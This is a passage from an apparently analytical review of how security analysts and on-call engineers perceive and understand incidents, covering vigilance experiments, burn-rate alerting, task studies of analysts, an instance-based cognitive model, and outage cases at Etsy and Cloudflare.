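Sawyer and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors' effects. Pace had the largest effect in this test, at 0.47, compared with 0.21 for time and 0.18 for the frequency of matches, although the faster rate was well below what vigilance researchers normally call fast. The group with the faster pace and rare matches did worst, falling to 44 percent in the last ten minutes.

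The decline over time rests on few observations. In the group with slow updates and rare matches, each volunteer had only four matches to find in ten minutes, so the group's drop from 96 to 75 percent is five more misses out of 24. The group with fast updates and frequent matches did not decline. Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts for cyber operators, but one short test of people who were not selected as SOC analysts is weak support for that. They first reported the experiment in a 2014 conference paper, also called *Cyber Vigilance*, so the two publications are one piece of evidence. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* also casts doubt on a large decline in tasks that require thought.

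Rarity also had an effect in a second experiment. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock gave participants 300 emails to handle, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks, and accuracy fell as attacks became rarer. Even 1 percent is far above the rate in NCSA's alerts. At 0.01 percent, a volunteer on the faster display would wait about ten hours for one match, so a laboratory can hardly test the rates that analysts face. Sawyer and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately worsen the problem by flooding a SOC with easily dismissed events that set off alerts.

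### Paging on symptoms

On-call engineers can avoid much of this load by choosing more carefully what to page for. A busy processor or a long queue often doesn't affect users, and Google's rule of paging on symptoms that threaten the service-level objective excludes those cases. The engineer can still check processor and queue readings after a page arrives.

Even when a team alerts on symptoms, it has to decide how much harm justifies paging someone. The retailer's objective is for 99.9 percent of logins to finish within a second, which leaves an error budget of 0.1 percent. The burn rate is the share of slow logins divided by the share the budget allows. At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts exactly 30 days.

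Suppose the team wants a page whenever one hour uses up 2 percent of the 30-day budget. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the threshold is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4, or 1.44 percent of the hour's logins being slow. When the attack starts at 14:00, one login in five becomes slow and the burn rate jumps to 0.20 / 0.001 = 200. If traffic is steady and the hour before was clean, the hourly average passes 1.44 percent after 60 × 1.44 / 20 = 4.3 minutes, so the engineer's phone rings shortly after 14:04. At that rate, the attack would use up the month's budget in 720 / 200 = 3.6 hours.

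With only that condition, the alert would stay active for most of an hour after the logins recovered. Teams therefore often require the burn rate over a shorter window, such as the last five minutes, to exceed the threshold as well.

Base rates trouble this alert much less than they trouble intrusion detection. It sums up thousands of logins, and a slow login is itself the harm, whereas a strange login is only a hint of harm. But the alert has gaps of its own:

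- If 1 percent of logins are slow, the burn rate is 10 and nobody gets a page, although the budget will be gone in three days. Teams add alerts with lower thresholds and longer windows to catch this.
- If every login fails in a country with 0.5 percent of the traffic, the burn rate is only 5.
- If a broken network link stops requests from arriving, the servers have no failures to count.
- At night, with 40 logins an hour, one slow login gives a burn rate of 25 and may wake someone for nothing.

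The alert also misses the 120 stolen accounts, because each of those logins succeeded. Security analysts can't simply copy the engineers' method, since an intruder who wants to stay hidden will avoid causing symptoms. They have to look for hints of harm and accept more false alerts as a result.

### Whether more telemetry means more awareness

The four attacks that NCSA's network alerts could not reveal suggest that some attacks are invisible without more telemetry. An analyst at a company that monitors other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that the more a customer shares, the better the SOC can do its job. However, Axelsson expected the base-rate problem to get worse as faster computers produced more records without a matching rise in attacks.

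Extra telemetry can reduce awareness. Suppose the analysts in the base-rate example can check 500 alerts a day, in no useful order. They get through about half of the 1,020 alerts and find about 10 of the 20 malicious events. The company then installs sensors that record another million events, 10 of them malicious and previously invisible. The same detector now produces about 2,030 alerts, 30 of them real, and the analysts find only about 7 of those in 500 checks.

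The result would be different if software ranked the alerts well, or if the new records went into a searchable store without raising alerts. The connection logs at NCSA raised no alerts, but Yang and colleagues could search them to find out which machines an attacker had scanned. So the claim holds better for telemetry that people search during an investigation than for telemetry that interrupts them. Still, some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees complained about how long their SIEM took to return search results.

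Analysts sometimes need information that the telemetry doesn't contain. At one SOC in the interviews, analysts noticed a huge amount of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team, who sat next to them but had no idea what it was. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed on the network without telling the SOC.

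## Comprehension by security analysts: task studies and a cognitive model

The analysts who noticed unusual traffic from a newly installed security tool couldn't tell what it was. Comprehension, level 2 of situation awareness, is the step from seeing that some machines are exchanging a lot of data to knowing that an intruder is copying files, or that a colleague has switched on a new scanner. Researchers can't observe this step directly, so they have studied analysts at work and built a computer model that judges network events roughly as a person might.

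### Asking analysts how they think

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for studying how people think as they do their jobs. Researchers interview practitioners, watch them work, give them questionnaires and diaries to fill in, record their eye movements or ask them to think aloud. For example, they might try to find out why a Tier 1 analyst triaging alerts opened the third one in the queue before the first.

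Zhong, Yen and colleagues (2015) explain in *An Integrated Computer-Aided Cognitive Task Analysis Method for Tracing Cyber-Attack Analysis Processes* why these methods are hard to use in a SOC. Analysts work rotating shifts and have little time for interviews. Thinking aloud distracts them, and their employers keep real attack data confidential. Experienced analysts may also be unable to fully explain their reasoning. The retailer's analyst, for example, might say only that the failed logins "looked like stuffing".

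For *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness* (2005), D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues got around some of this by working with the US Department of Defense, which sponsored the research. They interviewed and observed 41 analysts in seven organizations, some in the department and some in industry. For each kind of work, they described the steps analysts followed and tabulated the analysts' goals, decisions, knowledge needs and obstacles. *The real work of computer network defense analysts* (D'Amico and Whitley, 2008), which apparently draws on the same project, describes how analysts turn data into a diagnosis.

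### From raw data to an incident

D’Amico and Whitley arrange what analysts handle in a hierarchy: raw data, interesting activity, suspicious activity, events, incidents and intrusion sets. At the retailer, the login service's records are raw data, and the failed logins that trigger the alert are interesting activity. They become suspicious activity once the analyst has ruled out an innocent cause, such as a faulty phone app that keeps retrying an old password. When she is sure enough to report them, they are an event, and when the SOC confirms the attack, an incident. If someone later links it to similar attacks on other shops, it belongs to an intrusion set. (An "event" here is something an analyst has already judged worth reporting. Elsewhere in security the word usually means any logged record.)

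The login records stay the same throughout, but at each step a person interprets them and discards whatever seems irrelevant. This makes an early mistake hard for people at later steps to correct.

D'Amico and Whitley also distinguish six roles. Triage analysts filter out false alarms, and escalation analysts investigate the remaining alerts for longer and with more sources. Correlation analysts look for patterns across cases, while threat analysts study the attackers. The other two roles are incident response and forensic analysis, which means collecting and preserving evidence. Comprehension differs by role. A triage analyst may need only to understand that an alert deserves a closer look, whereas a threat analyst wants to know who is behind it and why.

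Much of this evidence comes from military networks of the early 2000s, before most companies moved to cloud services. Later task studies covered other settings and questions. Erbacher, Frincke and colleagues asked network analysts and managers about their goals and concerns to help design better displays (*A multi-phase network situational awareness cognitive task analysis*, 2010). Gutzwiller, Hunt and Lange focused on the human defender's awareness, which they called "cyber-cognitive" to distinguish it from the software's (*A task analysis toward characterizing cyber-cognitive situation awareness*, 2016). They describe a job in which priorities keep changing, so what an analyst needs to know also changes over the course of a shift.

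Goal-directed task analysis is one way to draw up such a list. The researcher starts from a goal, breaks it into decisions, and asks what a person has to perceive, understand and expect to make each one. The retailer's analyst has to decide whether to make 120 customers change their passwords, so the list would include which logins succeeded but not the number of database connections, which the on-call engineer needs. Ofte's *The awareness of operators* (2024) used this method in SOCs that guard critical infrastructure. D'Amico's team had begun publishing on the subject almost two decades earlier.

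### Thirty recorded investigations

Interviews produce general accounts of the work, so Zhong and colleagues recorded people as they investigated an attack to see their individual lines of reasoning. They recruited 13 full-time analysts, with help from the US Army Research Laboratory, and 17 doctoral students who specialized in security. Each participant had up to an hour to examine ten minutes of network data from a public data-analysis contest. The data contained 239 alerts from an intrusion detection system, 115,524 firewall records and three attacks.

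Participants worked in a program that logged 11 kinds of operation. It automatically recorded what they searched for, filtered and selected, and let them type each hypothesis as it occurred to them. It linked each hypothesis to the data they had selected, so the researchers could see what had prompted it without interrupting the participants.

One professional, whom Zhong and colleagues call P1, picked out a group of alerts about Internet Relay Chat (IRC). Attackers also use this chat system to control botnets, networks of hijacked computers. P1 noted that the connections broke the organization's policy. He then filtered the alerts for port 6667, which IRC normally uses, and wrote down two possible explanations, a botnet or false alerts. To choose between them, he applied the same filter to the firewall records, found connections between internal and external machines, and decided the botnet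 explanation was right.

P1 was right, but his evidence didn't fully support his conclusion. The firewall records showed that the connections had taken place, which was evidence against a faulty alert, but employees chatting with friends would have left similar records.

Another professional, P8, found the same botnet and then looked for other activity by its machines. He checked port 21, used for file transfers, and found that the firewall had refused every attempt he could see. Expecting the attackers to try another way out, he checked port 22, used for encrypted remote logins. He found three successful connections there and concluded that the botnet was sending stolen data out of the network. P8 found these three connections among 115,524 records because he already had an idea of the attack.

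D'Amico and colleagues describe analysts as progressing through three stages of situational awareness, but P1 and P8 went back and forth between stages. Each perceived a little, formed an idea, and used it to decide what to look at next.

The recordings omit some of the knowledge that matters most for comprehension. After the task, participants described their most important evidence and thoughts, and Zhong and colleagues split the answers into 318 themes. All but five appeared in the recordings. Those five concerned background knowledge and assumptions, such as which ports attackers favor. This knowledge is part of the analyst's mental model, and the researchers had to infer it from the order of participants' actions.

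They checked those inferences with only one analyst, P1, who had found all the attacks and whose reasoning was probably easier to follow than that of someone who got lost. He confirmed their account of why he filtered for port 6667. He also told them that he had suspected an attack on the DNS servers but dropped the idea without recording this in the program. The averages Zhong and colleagues report fit 27 recordings rather than 30, and they don't explain the difference. They left the comparison of experts with novices for later work.

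A follow-up, *Studying analysts' data triage operations in cyber defense situational analysis* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2017), proposes a system that uses such recordings. When a junior analyst has identified some malicious events, the system finds recordings of senior colleagues dealing with similar ones, so that the junior analyst can draw on their experience.

### How often researchers study sense-making

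Studies this detailed are rare in the literature on incident response. The 2026 review *SoK* selected 105 academic studies from 457 publications and used them to build a taxonomy of factors that help or hinder an organization's response. It groups the human factors by topic and assigns studies to each topic. Knowledge and skills account for 32 percent of these assignments, situation awareness for 23 percent and collaboration for 19 percent. Only three of the 105 studies appear under sensemaking, the process of working out what is going on.

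The review classifies situation awareness as knowledge, including an understanding of the organization's risks and attackers' current techniques. An analyst could have that understanding and still misread an alert. The categories were also hard to apply. When three researchers first sorted the same factors independently, their agreement was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.72 after they rewrote descriptions and merged commonly confused categories.

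The count of three understates the research on comprehension because *SoK* excludes studies of military organizations and studies that deal only with detection or analysis. Those exclusions would remove much of the work by D'Amico and Zhong, as well as the best-known attempt to model an analyst's comprehension mathematically.

### A model that judges by remembering

Experienced people may search their memory for similar cases, much as a junior analyst looks up a senior colleague's. According to instance-based learning theory, people decide what to do in a changing situation by recalling the past case that fits it best. In *Cyber Situation Awareness*, Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2013) used the theory to build a simulated analyst, partly because real analysts are in such demand that few have time for experiments.

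Each instance in the model's memory records one past network event. It lists the machine involved, the directory, whether the intrusion detection system raised an alert, whether the operation succeeded, and a label of "threat" or "nonthreat". When a new event arrives, the model retrieves the instance with the highest activation, a number representing how easily a memory is recalled. It then gives the new event that instance's label.

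If the label is "threat", the model adds one to a counter. When the counter reaches a fixed number, called the tolerance, the model declares a cyber attack, which in a real company would mean halting online operations. Until then it moves on to the next event. Dutt and colleagues treat retrieving an instance and labelling the event as the model's recognition and comprehension. The full theory also covers learning from feedback, which they left out because a defender rarely finds out during an attack whether a judgment was correct.

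An earlier version of the model appears in Dutt and Gonzalez (2011), *Cyber Situation Awareness through Instance-Based Learning*. The paper contrasts it with R-CAST, a program based on Gary Klein's theory that experts recognize a familiar type of situation and then mentally play out what could follow. R-CAST needs rules about attacks prepared in advance, whereas the instance-based model needs only examples, so a researcher can give two simulated analysts different past experience and compare them.

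### The activation equation

The activation A of a memory is the sum of three terms:

A = ln[(t − t₁)^(−d) + (t − t₂)^(−d) + …] + S + ε

Here t is the number of the current event, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the earlier events at which the model used this memory. The bracket grows with each use (frequency) and shrinks as the uses get older (recency). The decay rate d is 0.5, the standard value in ACT-R, a widely used computer model of human thinking. S is the similarity between the memory and the new event. It is 0 for a perfect match and falls by the squared difference on each attribute that doesn't match. The last term, ε, is random noise, so the model, like a person, doesn't always recall the same thing.

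Suppose the model has reached event 17, an operation on the file server that succeeded and raised an alert. Two memories compete.

- The recent memory is of a harmless event, used once, at event 16. It matches except that it had no alert, which costs (1 − 0)² = 1. Its activation is ln(1^(−0.5)) − 1 = 0 − 1 = −1.
- The old memory is of a threat, used once, at event 1. It matches perfectly. Its activation is ln(16^(−0.5)) + 0 = ln(0.25) ≈ −1.39.

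Without noise, the recent memory has the higher activation, so the model retrieves it and labels the event harmless, even though an identical threat is stored in memory. With the default noise, the model would still retrieve the old memory about one time in four. If the model had also used the old memory at event 8, that memory's activation would be ln(0.25 + 0.33) ≈ −0.54, high enough to be retrieved instead. An analyst who has just cleared a run of dull alerts might misjudge the next one in the same way.

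The similarity term depends on some arbitrary choices. Dutt and colleagues code a web server as 1, a file server as 2 and a workstation as 3. The model squares the differences, so a mismatch between a web server and a workstation counts four times as much as one between a web server and a file server, or between the presence and absence of an alert. A real analyst would hardly weigh them like that. Dutt and Gonzalez discuss an alternative from psychology, in which people compare things by counting their shared and differing features.

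### Early and late attackers

In the simulated "island-hopping" attack, the intruder captures a company's web server and uses it to reach the file server and then the employees' workstations. In the earlier version by Dutt and Gonzalez, the sequence has 25 events, eight of them threats. If nobody notices, the intruder controls the web server by event 8 and the file server by event 11, plants a malicious program that workstations download at event 19, and can take over a workstation at event 21. The intrusion detection system raises one false alert, misses one threat, and reports event 8 only after event 13.

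Dutt and colleagues kept the 25 events and eight threats but varied the timing, with an impatient attacker carrying out all the threats at the start and a patient one at the end. They gave the model a memory with either 90 or 10 percent threats and a tolerance of either one or seven perceived threats, then ran each of the eight combinations of attacker, memory and tolerance 500 times.

They scored detection with d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the hit rate, the share of threats the model labelled as threats, with the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events it labelled as threats. A d′ of 0 means that the two rates are equal, so the model doesn't distinguish threats from harmless events. A hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent would give a d′ of about 2. A negative d′ means that the false-alarm rate is higher than the hit rate.

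| Threats in memory | Tolerance | d′, early attacker | d′, late attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.71 | −2.63 |
| 90% | 7 | 2.26 | −2.63 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 10% | 7 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

A memory full of threats helps a great deal against an early attacker but does severe harm against a late one. Tolerance matters only against an early attacker, where a low tolerance helps a little more.

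The order of events explains most of this. A model with 90 percent threats in memory labels most events as threats, whatever they are. It tends to declare an attack at the first or second event with a tolerance of 1, and after about eight events with a tolerance of 7. A late attacker's first threat is event 18, and by then the model, at either tolerance, has usually shut the company down over harmless traffic.

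The timing results also need care, because an early declaration can be a false alarm. Dutt and colleagues measured timing as the share of the eight threats that had occurred when the model declared an attack. Against early attackers, the threat-rich models declared an attack after 53 percent of the threats and the threat-poor models after 93 percent. The figure was 51 percent for models with a tolerance of 1 and 95 percent for those with a tolerance of 7. Against late attackers, the threat-rich models' figure was only 10 percent, but in most of those runs the model had declared an attack before it began. Dutt and colleagues connect these early declarations with false alarms.

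They attribute the success against early attackers to recency, since early threats strengthen the model's memories of threats. That may be part of the reason, but a threat-rich model that stops within about eight events of an early attack has processed almost nothing but threats, so it has had almost no chance to raise a false alarm. A program that labeled nine in ten events as threats without examining them would probably do about as well. The threat-poor models usually processed most of the sequence, so they test more fairly whether the model can distinguish threats from harmless events, and their d′ never rose above 0.33.

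Dutt and colleagues also counted how often each model declared an attack before the sequence ended. The threat-rich models did so in 97 percent of runs and the threat-poor ones in 17 percent. The researchers call this accuracy because every sequence contained an attack, but a model that always declared an attack at the first event would score 100 percent. They ran no sequences without an attack, so the simulation can't show how often a threat-rich analyst would shut down a business that wasn't under attack. Few real alerts come from successful attacks, so such mistakes could be very common.

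Based on these results, Dutt and colleagues suggest training analysts on cases with many threats and testing recruits' willingness to take risks. They acknowledge that such training would not be enough against patient attackers. The training could do harm in an ordinary SOC, where an intruder may wait for months while nearly everything an analyst sees is harmless.

### Tests on people

The main weakness of these results is that they don't come from human participants. Dutt and colleagues say that their predictions need checking against human data, and they planned experiments in which people would train on many or few threats before facing early or late attackers.

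*Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection* (2015) reports a later, related experiment by Noam Ben-Asher and Gonzalez. They gave people with and without security knowledge a simplified intrusion detection system and asked them to pick out malicious events and decide whether a whole sequence of events was an attack. The knowledgeable participants caught more of the malicious events and raised fewer false alarms. Their knowledge helped less in deciding whether a sequence was an attack, which Ben-Asher and Gonzalez thought also required knowledge of the particular network.

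This result fits the model poorly in one respect. Storing more threats in the model's memory makes it more likely to classify anything as a threat, so hits and false alarms rise together. In people, security knowledge raised hits and lowered false alarms. The experiment doesn't refute the model, because security knowledge is not the same as having many threats in memory, but it suggests that expertise involves more than having encountered many attacks.

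The vigilance experiment by Sawyer and colleagues gives the model some indirect support. Volunteers caught a larger share of the signals when signals were frequent, as expected if frequent signals come to mind more easily, but boredom would explain the difference just as well. Neither experiment compared early with late attackers, so neither tests the model's most distinctive prediction.

### What a counter of threats cannot represent

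The model covers one narrow part of comprehension, the judgment that enough has gone wrong to call it an attack. It processes events in the order they arrive, whereas P1 and P8 searched for the records that would settle a question. P1 also weighed two explanations, a botnet and false alerts, which the model never does. When P1 reconsidered his suspicion about the name servers, he dropped it, but the model can't subtract a threat once it has counted it.

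The counter also adds up threats whether or not they are related, so seven suspicious events on seven unrelated machines count the same as seven steps of one intrusion. When the model signals an attack, it does not represent who is behind it, how the intruder got in or what damage is likely, all of which Barford and colleagues include in a defender's awareness.

The logins to the retailer's 120 stolen accounts succeeded and raised no alerts. On the model's four attributes, each would look like any customer signing in. The analyst recognized them as part of the attack because they came from the same 9,000 addresses as the failed logins.

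## Comprehension by on-call engineers during outages

Most research on how on-call engineers make sense of an outage comes from resilience engineering, the study of how people keep complicated systems working when something unexpected happens. Researchers in this field seldom use Endsley's three levels, and some distrust the whole concept of situation awareness. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker called it a folk model. Hollnagel also wrote with David Woods about how people respond to anomalies, and studies of software outages draw on that work. In these studies, engineers notice an anomaly, look for an explanation and plan a response. Noticing corresponds roughly to perception and explaining to comprehension, while planning requires projection. This mapping is an interpretation, and many of the researchers would probably object to it.

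The levels also overlap, because an engineer needs some comprehension before she can perceive that anything is wrong. An anomaly is something abnormal and unexpected, and what she expects depends on her mental model. A homepage that takes three seconds to load is an anomaly only to someone who knows that it usually takes half a second.

### The line of representation

Richard Cook, a physician who studied how complex systems fail, pictured a line between engineers and the software they run. The engineers are above the line, and the code, servers, databases and programs that install new versions are below it. The line consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces, and Cook named it the line of representation. An engineer who restarts a database types a command and infers from the reply that the database restarted, because she can't see it happen.

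SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, a report on a 2017 workshop, uses this picture as its framework. SNAFUcatchers is a consortium of Ohio State University, IBM, the online marketplace Etsy and the stock exchange IEX. Its members argue that engineers depend on mental models to interpret what is on the screen and to predict what a command will do. Each engineer's model covers only part of the system, contains mistakes and goes out of date as colleagues change the software. The report opens with "Woods' theorem", a plausible but unproven maxim that any one person's model rapidly becomes less accurate as the system becomes more complex.

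On-call engineers have an advantage over pilots and radar controllers. They can read the source code and query a running program during an outage, and often one of them wrote the part that failed. Less of the system is therefore hidden from them than the picture of a dividing line suggests, provided that someone knows where to look.

### Three anomalies at a workshop

About 20 people met in New York for the workshop, during a winter storm called Stella. Three teams each presented one anomaly chosen from their own work, and the other teams questioned them. The Ohio State researchers, who had spent weeks at the companies over the previous year, then identified common themes.

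In the first case, a team wanted to set up a single test server with the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. A default setting instead sent the upgrade to several hundred servers, in batches ten minutes apart, and the new version failed to start. The engineers had to estimate how many more servers they could lose while they looked for the cause. They had also lost some monitoring tools that ran on Apache. The site stayed up on a few servers where broken updating software had left the old version in place.

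The second team ran a service on which hundreds of other teams built and tested software. When it stopped responding, the engineers deleted stale machines, restarted everything and raised a limit, but the problem kept returning. The cause was a message queue that an outside provider ran. The provider's console showed the queue as healthy, and the provider said the same when asked. The engineers came to doubt this because they had seen errors from the queue in their own logs and knew of a recent capacity problem in the provider's data center. They moved to a new queue and the service recovered.

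In the third case, a server became so slow that even a command to list files took minutes. Nothing on the server looked wrong, and when the team switched to a backup, the backup slowed down too. A log-processing program on another machine had stopped keeping up, so log messages were piling up on the server. Another tool recorded every command the engineers typed and tried to write it to the same log, so each command hung until the write timed out. The company had installed this tool partly to help with incident reviews.

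Each team had trouble with a different level of situation awareness. The first failed to anticipate that an installation on one server could affect the rest, a level 3 error. The second had a false reading at level 1. The third perceived the slowness correctly but looked for its cause on the wrong machine, a level 2 error.

In all three cases SNAFUcatchers studied, participants described some version of "I didn't know that it worked this way." SNAFUcatchers found that the engineers scanned widely for clues before forming, testing and abandoning explanations, and that when confused they preferred basic commands and raw logs to sophisticated dashboards. However, the teams chose their own cases, and in all three the responders limited the damage before it became a full outage, so the cases can't show how a failed diagnosis differs from a good one.

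### An hour at Etsy

In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Allspaw (2015) studied a single outage in much more detail. On 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, Etsy's homepage stopped showing shoppers personalized items and fell back to a generic list. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers worked on the problem.

Allspaw used process tracing, a method that uses records of what people saw, said and did during an event to reconstruct how their thinking developed. He collected the engineers' chat messages, logs of the dashboards and graphs they opened, the alerts that fired and the times of code changes. He also interviewed the engineers using cued recall, in which records of an event help people remember what they were thinking at each point. He then built a timeline that separated diagnosis, coordination and attempts to limit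 the harm.

The times below come from *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a blog summary of the thesis. All are in the afternoon, US Eastern time.

- 1:06: Reports of a broken homepage start to arrive.
- 1:18: The engineers see that a request for data to fill the page's sidebar has become far slower.
- 1:24: They discuss whether a "featured shop" in the sidebar is to blame.
- 1:32: They trace the errors to requests about one particular shop, which has closed.
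- 1:36: They discover that a post on Etsy's blog links to that shop, and turn their suspicion to the part of the sidebar that shows blog posts.
- About 1:40: They decide to take the post down.
- 2:00 to 2:15: They turn the sidebar back on without the blog posts.

Etsy's software normally cached each response so that it didn't have to repeat the request. It didn't cache the error for the missing shop, so every visit to the homepage set off a new request. The engineers considered five explanations. They checked each explanation they shared against further evidence, and after each repair they watched to see whether it had worked.

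Allspaw identified three rules of thumb in the engineers' diagnosis. They first looked for a recent change to the software that coincided with the trouble. When they found none, they widened the search to anything that might have contributed. Among these possibilities, they started with the one that came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or a memorably difficult one. A fourth rule, for repairs, was to trust a colleague's review of a change more than automated tests. Twice the engineers released a change before the tests had finished.

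The hurried engineer at the retailer stopped after the first rule because a new version had gone live 40 minutes before the attack. At Etsy, that rule alone would not have found the cause, because the changes were to a shop and a blog post. The third rule closely resembles the instance-based model of security analysts, in which an analyst can rely on a recent memory over an older one that fits better. Allspaw found engineers using these rules during one outage, but did not test whether the rules help engineers find causes faster.

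### Explanations taken up and dropped

Marisa Grayson traced engineers' explanations through four incidents at web companies. She used chat logs from the same consortium's collection and spoke to people with firsthand knowledge of the incidents. For each incident, she charted which explanations engineers proposed, what evidence prompted each one, and which ones they acted on, revised or rejected.

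One of these incidents began before dawn with slow searches, a slow website and slow monitoring charts. The engineers switched to a second group of servers, which didn't help. Half an hour in, some blamed the cache, which keeps frequently used data ready, while others suspected the network. A network engineer with access to better traffic figures then found that the link between the company's two data centers was full. After about an hour, when the errors had already stopped, someone remembered that the company had started sending its backups across that link earlier in the week. Because backups ran weekly, the change had caused no trouble until then, and an engineer who checked only that morning's changes would have missed it.

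In another incident, a small share of requests disappeared. The usual logs showed no errors, because the requests never reached the servers that would have logged them. Engineers remembered a new rule that diverted some traffic to test machines, so they removed the machines, but requests kept disappearing. A network engineer then found an old, forgotten rule that sent requests to a machine that no longer existed. When he removed both rules, the problem stopped. The team restored the service without fully understanding the failure, and nobody established for certain why the new rule had revived the old one.

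Across the incidents, engineers proposed many explanations in a short time, acted on several while still unsure, and kept proposing new ones afterward. Rejected explanations were often useful, because checking them turned up facts that supported a better one. Engineers also tended to suspect recent changes, even when other evidence may have suggested another cause. Chat logs don't include explanations that engineers silently considered and dropped, so Grayson's charts probably undercount the explanations considered.

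### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. It published a detailed account of its worst outage since 2019 the same day the outage happened (Cloudflare, 2025). All times are UTC.

At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database. One query on that database builds a file for Cloudflare's bot detection, which uses machine learning to guess whether a request comes from a person or a program. After the change, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file grew past a 200-entry limit in the core proxy, the software that routes traffic. The newer version of the proxy crashed when it read the file.

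Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes. The new permissions were reaching the database machines gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had them. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. If half the machines had the new permissions, each file would have had an even chance of being bad. Good and bad periods would have lasted ten minutes on average, but some would have lasted five and others 25. With such irregular timing, an engineer watching the error graph would have been unlikely to guess that a scheduled job was causing the failures.

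Engineers perceived the problem quickly. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 according to the company's timetable, though it also gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, an engineer was investigating a minute later, and the incident call started at 11:35.

The engineers then suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, for three reasons given by Cloudflare. Internal errors don't usually go away and come back by themselves. There had recently been a series of very large attacks from the Aisuru botnet, and people in the incident chat room worried that this was another. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its network, also happened to go down at the same time, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both.

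A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a failed status page could mislead an engineer whose mental model of it is wrong. Suppose she initially gives an attack a one in ten chance. She thinks that one attacker in five would also take down the status page, and that the page would fail during an internal fault only one time in a thousand. Seeing it down multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, which raises them from 1:9 to about 22:1, or 96 percent. Now suppose she believes instead that worried customers rushing to load the page bring it down in one outage out of twenty. The same failure then multiplies the odds by only 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, and the probability of an attack is 31 percent.

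A second mistake overlapped with the first. From 11:32 to 13:05, the team investigated heavy traffic and errors in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products use, and tried to fix them by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Workers KV was failing because it depended on the failing core proxy. At 13:05, engineers made Workers KV and a login product bypass the current proxy, which reduced the harm. By 13:37, they were confident that the bot-detection file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, tested an old one successfully and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

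| Time | What the engineers thought | What was true | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | The change only makes existing permissions explicit | It also makes a query return duplicates | 3, wrong |
| 11:32 | Errors are rising | Errors are rising | 1, right |
| After 11:32 | Workers KV is causing trouble in other services | The proxy is failing, and Workers KV depends on it | 2, wrong |
| During the early investigation | An attacker may be behind the errors and the status page | A bad file causes the errors, and the status page is a coincidence | 2, wrong |
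| 13:37 | The file is the trigger | The file is the trigger | 2, right |

The error at 11:05 fits level 3 only loosely, because it happened before the outage began. There may have been another level 3 error after the main repair, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard that customers use to manage their sites from 14:40 to 15:30. Cloudflare does not say whether anyone had expected this.

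Cloudflare also doesn't say which finding ended the suspicion of an attack. The puzzling recoveries stopped once every database machine was producing bad files, which may have helped. The improvement at 13:05 may have helped too, because it pointed to the proxy. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (2025), an outside monitoring company's review, reports that affected sites had been returning server error codes since about 11:30, which suggested a fault in processing requests rather than in network connections. This didn't rule out an attack, since a flood of traffic can also make servers fail.

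The delay caused by the attack theory is hard to separate from the time diagnosis would ordinarily take. Once engineers focused on the file, they needed 53 minutes to get most traffic flowing. If they had focused on it at the start of the incident call and worked at the same speed, they would have finished at 12:28, about two hours earlier. Two hours is an upper limit, because any team would have needed some time to find the file. The attack theory also can't account for all of that time, since the team spent much of it on Workers KV. Meanwhile, visitors to customers' websites were getting error pages, and most people who tried to log in to their employers' systems through Cloudflare could not.

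This mistake fits Allspaw's third rule well, since the recent attacks came to mind easily and the symptoms seemed to fit. Responders using his first rule would have looked toward the right cause, a change made 23 minutes before the first errors, but only if they knew about the change and saw how a database permission could affect web traffic.

### Studies of diagnosis from 2025 and 2026

Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed seven professional developers fixing bugs in their own projects and analyzed recordings of five others who stream their work online. The 17 tasks took about 11 hours in total. Developers spent most of their effort building a mental model, but they extended it only as far as the repair required. One developer took almost two and a half hours to fix a bug in a program of more than a million lines,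 while claiming to know less than 5 percent of the code.

Li and Coblenz saw more vague speculation than testable hypotheses. They suggest that this explains an old disagreement between developers, who tell interviewers that they work like scientists, and observers, who see a looser process. It may also be a reason for some caution about Grayson's charts, where a chat message such as "could be the cache?" looks like a hypothesis even if its author had nothing definite in mind.

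Li and Coblenz scheduled their sessions in advance, so they saw no emergencies, in which several people usually work at once and mitigation comes first. For *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2026) interviewed 27 developers about how it feels to be confused by a program. They argue that long troubleshooting leads to mental fatigue, but they relied on developers' memories and did not watch them work.

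Starr and Storey also describe an earlier experiment by Böhme and colleagues, in which twelve engineers diagnosed 27 real bugs and essentially agreed on the explanation for each. Researchers can therefore score a person's comprehension of a bug in a single program against an agreed answer. Comprehension of an outage may be harder to score. SNAFUcatchers insist that none of their three anomalies had a root cause, because each arose from several weaknesses that had been harmless for weeks or months.

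*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experienced engineers recognized a familiar kind of fault from its symptoms and checked the likely cause directly, while newcomers reasoned from first principles. Recognizing a fault this way saves time when it really is the familiar kind, but at Cloudflare it was not.

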